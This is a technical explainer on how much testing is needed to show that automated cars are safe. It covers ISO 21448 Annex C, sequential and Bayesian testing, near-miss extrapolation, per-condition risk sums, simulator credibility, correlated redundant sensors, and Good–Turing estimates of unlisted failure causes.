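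For more automated cars, the same derivation gives test distances too long to drive. A draft of ISO/TS 5083, a companion document on automated driving, instead suggests that a Level 3 system needs about as much real-world test driving as a current Level 2 system. This suggestion is a judgement about what seems appropriate. Level 3 drivers may look away from the road, so by the same reasoning a Level 3 system should, if anything, need more evidence.

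### Counting dangerous behaviour instead of injuries

Annex C also offers a way to shorten the test. Dangerous behaviour is more common than injury, so engineers can reach a conclusion about it sooner. The annex splits the tolerable rate of harm into four factors:

rate of harm = rate of hazardous behaviour × P(exposure) × P(loss of control) × P(severe outcome)

For unwarranted braking, exposure means another vehicle is close enough behind to be in danger. Loss of control means the driver behind cannot avoid a collision, and a severe outcome is an injury of the kind the criterion covers. Each probability is conditional on the preceding step having happened.

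If the limit is again 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour and each of the three probabilities is 0.1, one unwarranted braking in a thousand injures someone. The tolerable rate of such braking is therefore 10⁻⁷ / 0.001, or 10⁻⁴ per hour. The stopping rule then requires about 30,000 hours of driving, which a hundred cars could complete in a month.

The three factors reduce the test from 82 years to 30 days, so the claim depends heavily on them. In ISO's example the values are artificial, and the annex assumes they are "known from field data". Putze and colleagues object that the values depend on the system. A car that drives mostly on motorways will have traffic behind it more often than one that stays in side streets, and a car that can operate only behind another vehicle will always have one in front. Data from an earlier model or from human drivers may therefore not apply.

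The factors can also depend on the triggering condition. If low sun makes the car brake for a shadow, it may also dazzle the driver behind, making them less able to stop. A value of 0.1 averaged over all weather would be too low in those conditions. Putze and colleagues therefore condition each probability on everything that came before it, whereas ISO's notation refers only to the previous step.

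Errors in the three probabilities multiply, so small errors in each can greatly change the amount of driving required. If each probability is really 0.2, one unwarranted braking in 125 causes an injury, and the required driving rises to 240,000 hours. Estimates from small samples can easily be wrong by this much. If engineers studied 100 cases of unwarranted braking and found a vehicle close behind in ten of them, the true share could be as high as 16 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The formula does not account for this uncertainty. Betschinske and colleagues tolerate the omission because many accepted benchmarks also lack confidence limits, but they say including the limits would strengthen the argument.

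Several kinds of behaviour can cause the same injury, so the limit must be divided among them. If five kinds get equal shares, the tolerable rate for each falls to 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour and the test lengthens to 150,000 hours, though the same driving can count towards all five. ISO's example does not sum the rates of different behaviours. Putze and colleagues include this step and also extend the chain back to the triggering conditions.

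The 30,000 hours thus support a bound on how often the car behaves dangerously. The bound on injuries is only as reliable as the three probabilities, which will often be expert estimates.

### Ten ways to reduce the driving

In work funded by the supplier Continental, Betschinske and colleagues looked for every published method of shortening such tests and found ten. For each, they asked whether engineers can calculate the saving, what could make the result invalid, what is still needed before the method can be used, and whether it works without knowledge of the system's internals. They rated the answers positive, neutral or negative, and acknowledge that the ratings are subjective.

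| Approach | How it reduces the driving | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the acceptance criterion | Counts hazardous behaviour instead of harm | Overlooked dependence between the factors |
| Splitting the hazardous behaviour | Counts a more frequent precursor, such as a false prediction of a collision | The link to the behaviour may differ in a new system |
| Redundancy | Sets an easier target for each independent channel | Channels may share a weakness |
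| Lower certainty | Accepts less confidence or a smaller safety factor | Weakens the claim itself |
| Sequential testing | Allows the test to continue after an event | Wrongly chosen hypotheses remove the guarantee |
| Bayesian statistics | Counts earlier knowledge as evidence | No agreed way to express that knowledge |
| High-yield routes | Favours roads where errors are likely | No worked-out correction for the bias |
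| Extreme-value analysis | Extrapolates from near misses | No agreed measure of a near miss |
| Virtual field test | Adapts old recordings to a new vehicle | No published method for checking the adaptation |
| Scenario-based testing | Tests chosen scenarios and weights them by frequency | No agreed threshold for sufficient coverage |

Sequential testing and splitting the acceptance criterion scored best. Lowering the certainty scored well on everything else, including ease of application and calculation, but its poor validity makes it a bad choice.

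None of the ten can fully replace field testing, and none is both widely accepted and fully worked out. Simulation does not reproduce sensors and surroundings faithfully enough. Scenario-based testing, which many researchers expect to dominate in future, still needs road data to show that the chosen scenarios cover what happens on the road.

The review singles out methods that study precursors of dangerous behaviour as the most important for further research, because they also reveal how the system works. This is plausible, though the review's two lead researchers have each published such a method.

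### Testing in sequence

With the ordinary stopping rule, a single event ends the test in failure. Sequential testing, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, lets engineers weigh the evidence as it accumulates. They take two hypotheses, for example that the car is just at the limit and that it is twice as good, and calculate the ratio of the observed record's probability under one to its probability under the other. They stop testing when this ratio crosses an upper or lower boundary.

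This example uses the limit of 10⁻⁴ unwarranted brakings per hour, with a 5 per cent chance of passing a car at the limit and a 20 per cent chance of rejecting one with half that rate. Under Wald's formulas, the car passes after about 55,000 hours without an unwarranted braking, and each one that occurs adds about 14,000 hours to the requirement. The car fails if three occur within the first 10,000 hours.

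The shortest possible sequential test is thus longer than the 30,000 hours required by the ordinary rule. Betschinske and colleagues show that this is nearly always so. If the chance of passing a bad car is set at 1 per cent, sequential testing has a shorter minimum only when the company accepts a chance of more than about 92 per cent of rejecting a good one. The advantage of sequential testing is that a car twice as good as required passes about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for the ordinary test, and the engineers do not have to start again after an event.

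The guarantee holds only if both hypotheses are at least as strict as the limit. In 2024, Almasri, Fan and Mudunuri proposed a version that compares a barely acceptable system with a worse one. This version requires less driving, but Betschinske and colleagues point out that it no longer limits the chance of passing an unacceptable system as the ordinary test does.

### Starting from what the assessor already believes

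A 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, made calculations of the required mileage widely known. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Under the same stopping rule at 95 per cent confidence, a self-driving car would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour day and night would need more than 12 years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a 20 per cent improvement on human drivers, with some deaths occurring, would take about five billion miles.

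These figures leave out anything known about the car before the test. Bayesian statistics allows an assessor to include that knowledge. The assessor expresses a belief about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it with the test results to obtain the posterior. From the posterior, the assessor can make a direct statement such as "the rate is below the limit with 95 per cent probability", which the ordinary test cannot provide.

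The required amount of driving depends on the prior. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, it is the same as under the stopping rule, and the formula in Annex C comes from a Bayesian paper by Littlewood and Wright (1997). Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, gives more weight to rates near zero and reduces the 30 million hours to about 19 million without any additional evidence. Betschinske and colleagues therefore recommend the uniform prior until the field agrees on how to convert expert knowledge into a better one.

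Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, take a more cautious route called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, for example 90 per cent confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. For a test without deaths, this prior puts the 90 per cent exactly at the hoped-for rate and the other 10 per cent just above the limit, where accident-free driving is least able to rule it out. The required distance is then

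miles = ln(19 × (1 − belief) / belief) / (limit − hoped-for rate)

The 19 is 95 per cent divided by 5 per cent. With a belief of 0.9, the limit of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile requires 69 million miles of driving, a quarter of the RAND figure. With a belief of 0.1, it requires 476 million miles.

Most of the reduction in driving comes from the assessor's prior belief. An assessor who was already 95 per cent confident would need no driving. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this belief on the record of similar systems and on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. This is reasonable for a subsystem that stops the car after a computer failure, but harder to justify for one that relies on the same camera as the detector it supervises, since low sun would blind both.

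The method can also require more driving than the older calculations. If 43 people had died and the company wanted to show the 20 per cent improvement, it would need 79 billion miles, about 16 times the RAND figure, even with the 90 per cent belief.

Zhao and colleagues also calculated how much driving a software update would need after the old version had completed its 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further driving. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident of this, it needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80 per cent it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. The same figures apply to moving an unchanged car to a new city. Few assessors could justify 99 per cent confidence in an update to learned perception, because retraining can improve performance on one kind of image and worsen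 it on another.

More recent work shows that cautious methods can still be too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that permits or blocks the car's planned actions. Its log may record a failure without recording whether it was a missed danger or a false alarm. This missing detail made no difference when no failures had occurred. After one failure, an analysis that separated the two types could require about a thousand times more successful decisions to restore the original confidence than one that did not. Under weaker prior assumptions, no number of successes was enough to restore it.

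Salako and Muhammad also tested the assumption of independence. When they allowed for doubt about it, confidence first rose as successes accumulated, then fell towards zero. A very long run without failure may mean only that the car has stayed in easy conditions. They advise using their results only between significant software updates or changes in the operating environment.

### Extrapolating from near misses

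Extreme-value analysis uses near misses, which the stopping rule does not count. A car that has never crashed may have come close many times, and how often and how close it came can help estimate the chance of a crash. Hydrologists use the same mathematics to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

Engineers first choose a measure of closeness, often time to collision, which is the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. They then fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a family of curves that describes the tail of many kinds of data, to all encounters below a threshold. A time to collision of zero is a crash, so they can use the fitted curve to estimate the probability of one. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) uses this procedure to predict yearly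 crashes at road intersections from simulated conflicts.

Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson applied such methods to recordings of ordinary driving. Betschinske and colleagues report that the resulting collision rates agreed with traffic statistics and that estimating them took far less driving than the stopping rule requires. But the estimates depended strongly on the chosen measure of closeness and on details of the fit.

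Suppose, for example, that 10,000 hours of driving contain 200 encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds, and the fitted curve has a scale of 0.3 seconds. Its shape parameter controls how quickly the tail falls away. The estimated crash rate per hour is 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ with a shape of 0, 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ with a shape of 0.1, and 2 × 10⁻⁵ with a shape of −0.1. A shape of −0.2 implies that a crash is impossible. With only 200 encounters, engineers could not reliably tell these shapes apart.

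Extrapolation also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the recorded near misses. This may hold for a car that follows others too closely, since the gap can shrink gradually until the cars collide. The assumption can fail for missed pedestrians. If a car brakes normally for every pedestrian it detects but not at all for one it misses because of glare, thousands of comfortable stops provide little information about such misses.

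## Calculating risk one triggering condition at a time

Engineers can learn little about missed pedestrians from comfortable stops, but they can study the circumstances in which the misses happen. They estimate how often the car encounters a triggering condition, such as low sun, and how often it then behaves dangerously. Both rates are easier to estimate than a rate of injury, because low sun is far more common than injury and a test team can stage encounters with it.

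### Splitting one rate into two estimates

The calculation is a single multiplication:

rate of hazardous behaviour = rate of triggering condition × P(hazardous behaviour | triggering condition)

The vertical bar means "given". *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) proposed the method, and Betschinske and colleagues report that ISO adopted it in Annex C of ISO 21448. The paper's example is a car driving at constant speed along a straight road that must stop for stationary objects. The company wants to show fewer than one collision in 100,000 km. If traffic statistics show fewer than one such object per 100 km, and tests show that the car fails to register an object in time on fewer than one in 1,000 approaches, the collision rate is below 0.01 × 0.001, or 10⁻⁵ per kilometre.

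Both limits come from samples, so either could be wrong. If each has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 10 per cent, and the company can claim the product of the two limits with only 90 per cent confidence. To claim 95 per cent, it has to divide the permitted 5 per cent between the two estimates, for example 2.5 per cent each. If the two data sets are independent, the combined chance of error is 9.75 per cent instead of 10, so the company needs slightly less testing.

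Vaicenavicius and colleagues also calculated sample sizes for a stricter limit of one collision in a million km at 90 per cent confidence. They assumed a car that meets an object every 2,000 km and misses one object in 2,000. About 26,500 km of road observations and 15,900 approaches to an object would give each estimate an 80 per cent chance of success. Under the ordinary stopping rule, the company would have to drive 2.3 million km without a collision.

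This method reduces the driving needed only if the company can put objects in the car's path on a test track or use suitable recordings. A car that meets an object every 2,000 km would have to drive almost 32 million kilometres to meet 15,900 of them, far more than the direct test requires. Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore suggest laboratory experiments for the perception system and public data for the number of objects.

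They also had to allow for misses that persist from frame to frame. To prove a car safe, they assume the worst possible dependence between misses and take the lowest miss rate of any frame as the probability of a collision. To prove a car unsafe, an assessor must instead treat the misses as independent. Engineers can avoid this choice by counting whole encounters rather than frames.

### Pedestrians in front of a low sun

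The previous calculation gave a tolerable rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour for unwarranted braking. To keep the arithmetic comparable, suppose the company sets the same limit on failing to brake for a pedestrian. A real limit would have to be stricter, because hitting a pedestrian is much more likely to injure someone.

If the car meets a pedestrian in front of a low sun once in 100 hours, a limit of 10⁻⁴ failures per hour allows it to fail in at most 10⁻⁴ / 10⁻² = 1 per cent of these encounters. A failure means that the detector misses the pedestrian for long enough to make the car behave dangerously. A detector that fails in exactly 1 per cent of encounters has a probability of 0.99ⁿ of getting through n independent encounters without a failure. This probability falls below 5 per cent at n = 299, so 299 encounters without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is at most 1 per cent, at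 95 per cent confidence. If the company reserves half of the 5 per cent chance of error for its estimate of how often the condition occurs, it needs 368 encounters without a failure.

The rate estimate needs no detector, so the company can use recordings from older cars. If 4,000 hours of recordings contain 25 pedestrians in front of a low sun, the rate is below 0.0092 per hour at 97.5 per cent confidence, just under the assumed rate of once in 100 hours. The recordings must cover the seasons and streets in which the new car will drive. They must also be complete, because a car that saves a recording only when its detector has found a pedestrian will never save a miss. Vaicenavicius and colleagues exclude such sampling because it makes the detector look better than it is.

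Waiting for the encounters on public roads would again save no time, since 299 encounters at one per 100 hours take 29,900 hours, almost the 30,000 hours of the stopping rule. A team with a test track, a west-facing road and a few dozen volunteers or dummies could stage 368 encounters in weeks. But staged encounters support a claim about public roads only if they resemble real ones in clothing, background, distance and sun angle, and the company has to judge whether they do.

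Betschinske and colleagues describe the same multiplication for a trigger inside the system, the false collision predictions that precede unwarranted braking. Engineers multiply the rate of these predictions by the probability that the braking logic acts on one. Estimating that probability still requires a large sample. Recordings from an earlier model could supply it, but only if the false predictions in them resemble those of the new car, and nobody has established how to show that they do.

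### Adding up the ways one injury can happen

Low sun is one condition among many. Putze and colleagues extend the calculation to all known conditions and carry it through to the injury. They consider every triple of a triggering condition T, a hazardous behaviour B and a hazardous event E that can lead to a particular harm H:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(H | E, B, T)

For the pedestrian in low sun, the four factors are the probabilities that the car meets the condition, that it then fails to brake, that the pedestrian is still in its path, and that the car injures her. The sum runs over all triples. It is an upper bound because an injury that involves two conditions, such as low sun and a wet road, counts twice. Engineers who find the bound too loose can subtract the overlaps, but then they also have to estimate how often the conditions coincide.

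The bound addresses three objections that Putze and colleagues raise to ISO's four-factor formula. The first is that the formula omits conditionals, an omission that can cause a large error. Suppose drivers can avert an average of 90 per cent of dangerous approaches to a slow vehicle across all weather, but only 40 per cent in fog. If a driver-assistance system errs mainly in fog, the probability of losing control is about 0.6. An engineer who uses the all-weather average would enter 0.1 and underestimate the risk about sixfold.

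ISO's formula also does not add up the risks from different causes of the same harm. In the example of the truck with ice on its roof, flying ice can injure the car's occupants because the car follows too closely or because its evasive manoeuvre is badly specified. The combined risk from both causes must stay within the limit on such injuries, so neither cause can be allowed the whole limit.

Because the factors differ from one system to another, Putze and colleagues conclude that a single validation target is not enough. The company must validate every factor for its own system or justify using a value from elsewhere. This makes the bound a lot of work to apply. With 50 conditions, four behaviours and three events, there could be 600 triples, each requiring a product of four factors. The bound also covers only harm that arises through a listed triple, so it omits harm from conditions that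 nobody has identified.

The number of conditions greatly affects how much testing is needed. If 50 conditions each occur once in 100 hours and share the limit of 10⁻⁴ failures per hour equally, each may contribute 2 × 10⁻⁶. The car may then fail in at most 0.02 per cent of encounters with each condition. Showing this takes about 15,000 failure-free encounters per condition, or 750,000 in all, and still allows a 5 per cent chance of error for each condition. If the company wants 95 per cent confidence in the whole sum, it must divide the 5 per cent among 50 occurrence rates and 50 failure probabilities, which raises the requirement to about 38,000 encounters per condition.

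A pooled test would need far fewer encounters. Together, the 50 conditions occur once every two hours, so the car may fail in up to 0.02 per cent of all encounters. About 15,000 encounters, drawn at random in proportion to how often each condition occurs, would show this. But only about 300 of them would involve low sun, which is enough to rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent but not one of 0.5 per cent. The average would be acceptable even if pedestrians in low sun faced 25 times the failure rate permitted under equal shares. A company that pools its tests therefore has to argue separately that no group of road users bears an unreasonable risk, as ISO requires.

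### Estimating risk from recorded traffic

Engineers can try to estimate the risk itself instead of testing against a limit. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes the general method, in which engineers multiply the exposure to each scenario by the probability of a crash and its consequences, and integrate over all scenarios in the operational design domain. *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (De Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues, 2021) does this calculation for an adaptive cruise control in three kinds of situation.

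Their data came from 20 experienced drivers who each drove a 50 km route six times, in a car with three radars and a camera. The 63 hours of driving included 1,300 cases in which the vehicle ahead slowed down, 297 in which another vehicle cut in, and 291 in which the car approached a slower vehicle. The researchers described each case by two or three numbers, such as speeds and gaps, and fitted a smooth probability distribution to them. They could then draw new cases from the distribution, including some more extreme than any recorded.

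They simulated 10,000 such cases for each kind of situation and selected the 200 that came closest to a crash. They then simulated more cases concentrated around these 200, and gave each result a lower weight to correct for the concentration. This technique, called importance sampling, produces more crashes without exaggerating their frequency. They used a published formula to convert impact speed into the probability of at least a moderate injury. The simulation also included a human driver who took over after a collision warning, with an average reaction time of 0.92 seconds.

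In *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023), two of the researchers used the same data to examine how uncertain such estimates are. This time no driver intervened, and they counted crashes instead of injuries.

| Situation | Cases per hour | Injuries per hour, with driver (2021) | Crashes per hour, no driver (2023) | Uncertainty of crash rate |
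|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead slows down | 20.6 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.151 | ±22% |
| Vehicle cuts in | 4.71 | 1.75 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0089 | ±75% |
| Approach to a slower vehicle | 4.62 | 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.043 | ±56% |

The crash rates are high because de Gelder and Op den Camp deliberately chose a simple cruise control from the literature. The uncertainties are more instructive than the rates. The researchers estimated them by repeatedly resampling the recorded cases with replacement and recalculating the crash probability. The limited recordings contributed about ten times as much uncertainty as the limited number of simulations, so more simulations would hardly have reduced the overall uncertainty. After about 37 hours of driving, a single recorded approach at 27.9 m/s to a vehicle travelling at 11.5 m/s visibly raised the estimated risk.

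These uncertainties do not account for the choice of distribution. *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2025) compares two ways of fitting a distribution to the same 2,916 cut-ins from German motorways. Kernel density estimation, which the earlier studies used, places a small bell curve on every recorded case and adds the curves together. A normalizing flow is a neural network that reshapes one standard bell curve until it fits the data. On average, kernel density estimation gave a collision probability about 40 times higher than the normalizing flow did.

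The normalizing flow fitted the data better overall, but crashes happen at the extremes, where it did no better than kernel density estimation and did worse with small samples. The researchers had no true collision rate to compare against, so they could not determine which estimate was closer. When they repeated the kernel estimate with all the data, the results hardly varied, so an assessor who saw only that spread would have thought the estimate was precise. An estimate of this kind needs to be checked against at least one other distribution.

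The 2021 study also simulated two triggering conditions. Weak braking, limited to 3 m/s² as on a slippery road, made injuries about 50 times more likely when the vehicle ahead slowed down. Poor visibility, which limited the driver's view to 60 metres, made no difference in that situation or in cut-ins, where the other vehicle was already close. It greatly increased the risk when the car approached a slower vehicle, because the driver could no longer correct the cruise control in time. This supports Putze and colleagues' objection about missing conditionals, since the probability that the driver averts an injury depends on the condition.

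These figures apply only while the condition is present. On a road that is slippery for 1 per cent of the driving time, weak braking would add about 50 × 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.01, or 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour. The calculation assumes that vehicles ahead slow down as often and as sharply on slippery roads as on dry ones. De Gelder and colleagues warn that this assumption may be hard to justify, and left the frequency of both conditions out of their results. They also found that the number of cases per hour varied more than a constant rate would produce, so exposure measured on one route in good daytime weather may not hold elsewhere. Putze and colleagues add that exposure measured with human drivers cannot simply be applied to an automated car.

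The study's most important omission for learned perception is the detector. The simulated cruise control received the correct distance and speed of every vehicle within 150 metres, so the study estimated only the risk from its control rules. To include missed vehicles, engineers would have to simulate both the sensor data and the neural network's output.

### When a simulated failure rate counts

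Ten thousand simulated encounters without a failure show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the car fails in fewer than 0.03 per cent of simulated encounters. To transfer this to the road, engineers have to show that the simulation does not leave out failures that would happen there. They can write the requirement as a sum:

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(real failure where the simulation shows none)

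The team can easily estimate the first probability in the simulator. For the second, it needs real encounters, each with a simulated copy. If the limit for low sun is 1 per cent and the team allots half of it to each probability, it needs 598 real encounters, with none in which the car fails but succeeds in the simulated copy. Testing the 1 per cent limit directly would take only 299 real encounters without a failure, and the team cannot get below that number however it divides the limit.

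On statistics alone, then, simulation does not reduce the number of real tests needed for a single condition. It does reduce that number if the team can assume that evidence about the simulator carries over from the scenes tested to others, for example that a simulator that reproduces glare correctly on ten streets will also do so on a thousand. An assessor should examine that assumption as an engineering argument about optics, cameras and software.

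The team can strengthen the argument by comparing the simulated and real detectors' scores and the time each takes to find the pedestrian, as well as the outcomes. Every encounter provides these measurements, whereas few end in failure. If the simulated detector finds pedestrians half a second earlier than the real one, a few dozen encounters may be enough to show it. The comparison should include glare severe enough to make the real detector fail often, because a simulator could reproduce easy encounters perfectly and still be wrong about the glare level at which the detector fails.

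Vaicenavicius and colleagues doubt whether anyone could build a sufficiently accurate model of traffic and prove that it matches reality. De Gelder and colleagues are more hopeful, but say a company needs evidence that its simulations match reality before it relies on the results. They suggest checking the simulations against proving-ground tests.

ISO has published the first internationally agreed method for judging a simulator, ISO/PAS 34506:2026, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* of 5 November 2026. It covers how well the virtual test environment performs, how its developers built it and how testers use it. Covering use is sensible, because a simulator that is accurate for cut-ins on a dry motorway may be useless for pedestrians in glare.

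The ISO document supports two new sets of rules for automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Both require manufacturers to combine virtual, track and road tests and to show that their test environments are credible. Highways News notes that the document can support the evidence for approval but does not replace the regulatory requirements. Developers still need to compare a qualified simulator with real encounters for the particular detector and triggering condition.

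### Redundant sensors and shared causes

A car with two sensors that can each detect a pedestrian fails to detect her only if both sensors miss her. Betschinske and colleagues report that Annex C lets a company set separate, easier targets for such sensor channels, provided that each can do the job alone and they share no weakness.

Using two independent channels can greatly reduce the testing needed. The limit of 0.02 per cent of encounters required about 15,000 encounters without a failure. If two channels fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply, so each may fail in 1.4 per cent of encounters (0.014 × 0.014 is about 0.0002). Showing this takes about 260 failure-free encounters per channel, even with the permitted error divided between them. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) relied on this effect. It set a target of 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour,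 which would take more than a billion hours of driving to test directly, and asserted that some pairs of sensors have "completely non-correlated errors".

A condition that impairs both sensors can remove most of the benefit of having a second one. Suppose that fog is present in 1 per cent of encounters, that a camera and a lidar each miss half the pedestrians in fog, and that each misses 0.5 per cent otherwise. Each sensor then misses about 1 per cent overall, and multiplying these averages gives a 0.01 per cent chance that both miss the same pedestrian. If the misses are independent within each condition, the correct figure is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.25 per cent. This is about 25 times higher, because almost all the double misses happen in fog.

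In this example the sensors err independently within each weather condition, and the mistake is averaging their error probabilities over the weather before multiplying them. Vaicenavicius and colleagues expect the dependence between camera and lidar to be very weak once engineers have accounted for atmospheric conditions and scene layout. This is a good reason to calculate risk one condition at a time. Doing so also shows that the best second sensor depends on the condition. Sunlight determines the camera's image but should not change the lidar signal, so lidar is a good second sensor when the sun is low. Radar is better in fog, which affects it little.

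Named conditions never capture all the dependence between sensors' errors, since "fog" includes both thin mist and fog that hides everything beyond 20 metres. Betschinske and colleagues describe how Berk and others used two statistical models to derive requirements for individual sensors from a requirement for the whole perception system. In the binomial model, every sensor has the same miss probability in every encounter and the sensors err independently. In the beta-binomial model, the sensors still share one miss probability, but it varies between encounters, with most encounters easy for every sensor and a few hard for all of them.

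The difference is large even for a modest correlation. The following figures are for three sensors that each miss 1 per cent of pedestrians on average. A car that acts on a majority vote fails when at least two sensors miss, while a car that brakes when any sensor detects a pedestrian fails only when all three miss.

| Model | Correlation between misses | At least two sensors miss | All three sensors miss |
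|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial | 0 | 0.030% | 0.0001% |
| Beta-binomial | 0.1 | 0.29% | 0.021% |
| Beta-binomial | 0.3 | 0.63% | 0.14% |

If the sensors' errors are independent, the design in which any sensor can trigger braking is 200 times better than the limit of 0.02 per cent, but a correlation of only 0.1 puts it slightly over the limit. This design also brakes for any sensor's false detection, so it can brake unnecessarily almost three times as often as a car with one sensor. A majority vote prevents most of this unnecessary braking but, at the same correlation, misses about 14 times as many pedestrians as the first design.

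The company therefore has to measure the correlation, which takes much of the testing that redundancy was supposed to save. If each of two sensors misses in 1 per cent of encounters, ruling out a correlation of 0.1 or more takes about 2,750 encounters without a double miss, about ten times the 260 that each channel needed under independence. The beta-binomial model also treats the sensors as interchangeable, but a camera and a radar are not.

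Physical arguments can support the claim that different types of sensor fail independently, but they are little help for separate neural networks that do the same task. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) also states that redundant subsystems greatly reduce the test data needed for each one, but in its experiments the networks' errors remained correlated even when the researchers trained the networks to behave independently or gave them data from different simulated sensors. Two networks that learned from similar images may both fail on the same unusual pedestrian, even in perfect weather with both sensors working well.

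## Estimating the risk from conditions nobody has listed

A pedestrian whom two separately trained networks both miss in perfect weather may not match any condition on the engineers' list. The sum that Putze and colleagues use to bound the risk covers only listed triggering conditions, so it leaves her out. The full rate has two parts:

rate of hazardous behaviour = rate from listed conditions + rate from unlisted conditions

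If the limit is, say, 10⁻⁴ failures per hour and the listed conditions already cause that many, the car meets the limit only if unlisted conditions never cause a failure. A company therefore has to reserve part of the limit for unlisted conditions and show that the failures they cause stay within that part.

### What Clause 11 asks for

Clause 11 of ISO 21448 covers unknown scenarios. At the end of it, ISO asks for two documents: validation results for unknown hazardous scenarios and an evaluation of the residual risk. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the validation results must show that the residual risk from these scenarios meets the acceptance criteria.

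The standard largely lets the company choose its evidence. The literature review *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 suggested methods for evaluating residual risk but finds no measure for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) interprets the standard as requiring statistics-based testing for unknown scenarios. This interpretation would make Clause 11 stricter than the clauses Putze and colleagues examined, which allow a company to evaluate risk without calculating it.

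Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe the work under Clause 11 as exploration to uncover unknown unsafe scenarios. A team that discovers 30 new triggering conditions in a month still has to estimate how much risk comes from the conditions it hasn't found. Its record of discoveries can help, because the more often a failure has a new cause, the more causes are probably still missing from the list.

### Counting the causes that appear only once

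Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good turned this intuition into a formula while breaking Enigma ciphers at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, as the encyclopedia article *Good–Turing frequency estimation* recounts. The formula estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen before:

P(new kind) ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

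The formula works because the next observation is in much the same position as one picked at random from the data, provided that all observations are independent and come from the same source. The picked observation is new compared with the others only if none of them is of the same kind. If 60 out of 2,000 observations are the only ones of their kind, the chance of picking one of them is 60 in 2,000, and the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is about the same. The formula doesn't require knowing how many kinds exist or how common each one is.

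Suppose a company logs 2,000 perception failures in 100,000 hours of driving, and 60 of them have a cause that appears only once. About 3 per cent of the next failures should then have a cause not yet in the log. If another 30 causes appear exactly twice, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 4 per cent. Dividing the 60 by the hours instead of the failures gives an estimated rate of about 6 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour from causes missing from the log.

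Some causes missing from the log may still be on the experts' list. If the experts had listed 25 of the 60 before the driving began, only 35 were unlisted. The chance that the next failure's cause appears in neither the log nor the list is then 35 in 2,000, or about 1.8 per cent.

The estimate is a probability, so it does not show how many causes are missing. The 3 per cent could come from ten causes or ten thousand. The National Academies list a related problem, estimating how many object classes are absent from the training data, as an open research question.

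### What the estimate leaves out

The formula gives every failure the same weight, whether the detector missed a traffic cone for a moment or a child for three seconds. Engineers can partly correct this by counting only the failures that made the car behave dangerously. If six of the 60 did, new causes should produce dangerous behaviour about 6 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, which is below the limit of 10⁻⁴. But with a count of only six, the true rate could be from about 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, so it might exceed the limit. The count of deaths would almost certainly be zero, which would make an estimate based on it useless.

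The result also depends on how finely engineers divide the causes. If they sort all 2,000 failures into "camera", "lidar" and "software", no cause appears only once, so the estimate is zero. If they treat every image as its own cause, all 2,000 causes appear once and the estimate is 100 per cent. Neither estimate is useful, although both are calculated correctly. A sensible rule is to give two failures the same cause if the same remedy would prevent both, and to settle the categories before anyone examines the log.

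Repeated entries can make the estimate too low. If one stretch of glare produces ten entries, a cause that the car has encountered only once looks common, so engineers should count encounters instead of entries. The log must also include failures that had no consequences, which the car may not have detected.

Finally, the formula assumes that the next failure comes from the same mixture of conditions as the logged failures, so it cannot account for a new type of vehicle that goes on sale after the logging ends.

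### Collecting every type of scenario

A related calculation is the coupon collector's problem, the problem of working out how many packets a collector must buy to get every picture in a series. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) treat driving scenario types such as "cut-in" and "lane change" as the pictures. They add an imaginary undiscovered type with a chosen probability, then simulate how many recorded scenarios it takes to see every type, including the imaginary one.

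In one example, a company's 50,000 recorded scenarios contain 45 types. A missing type that makes up at least one scenario in 10,000 would appear within 46,561 recordings with 99 per cent probability. Since the company has more recordings than that, Hauer and colleagues conclude with 99 per cent confidence that no such type is missing. They calculate that the company would need about 513,000 recordings to rule out a type ten times rarer.

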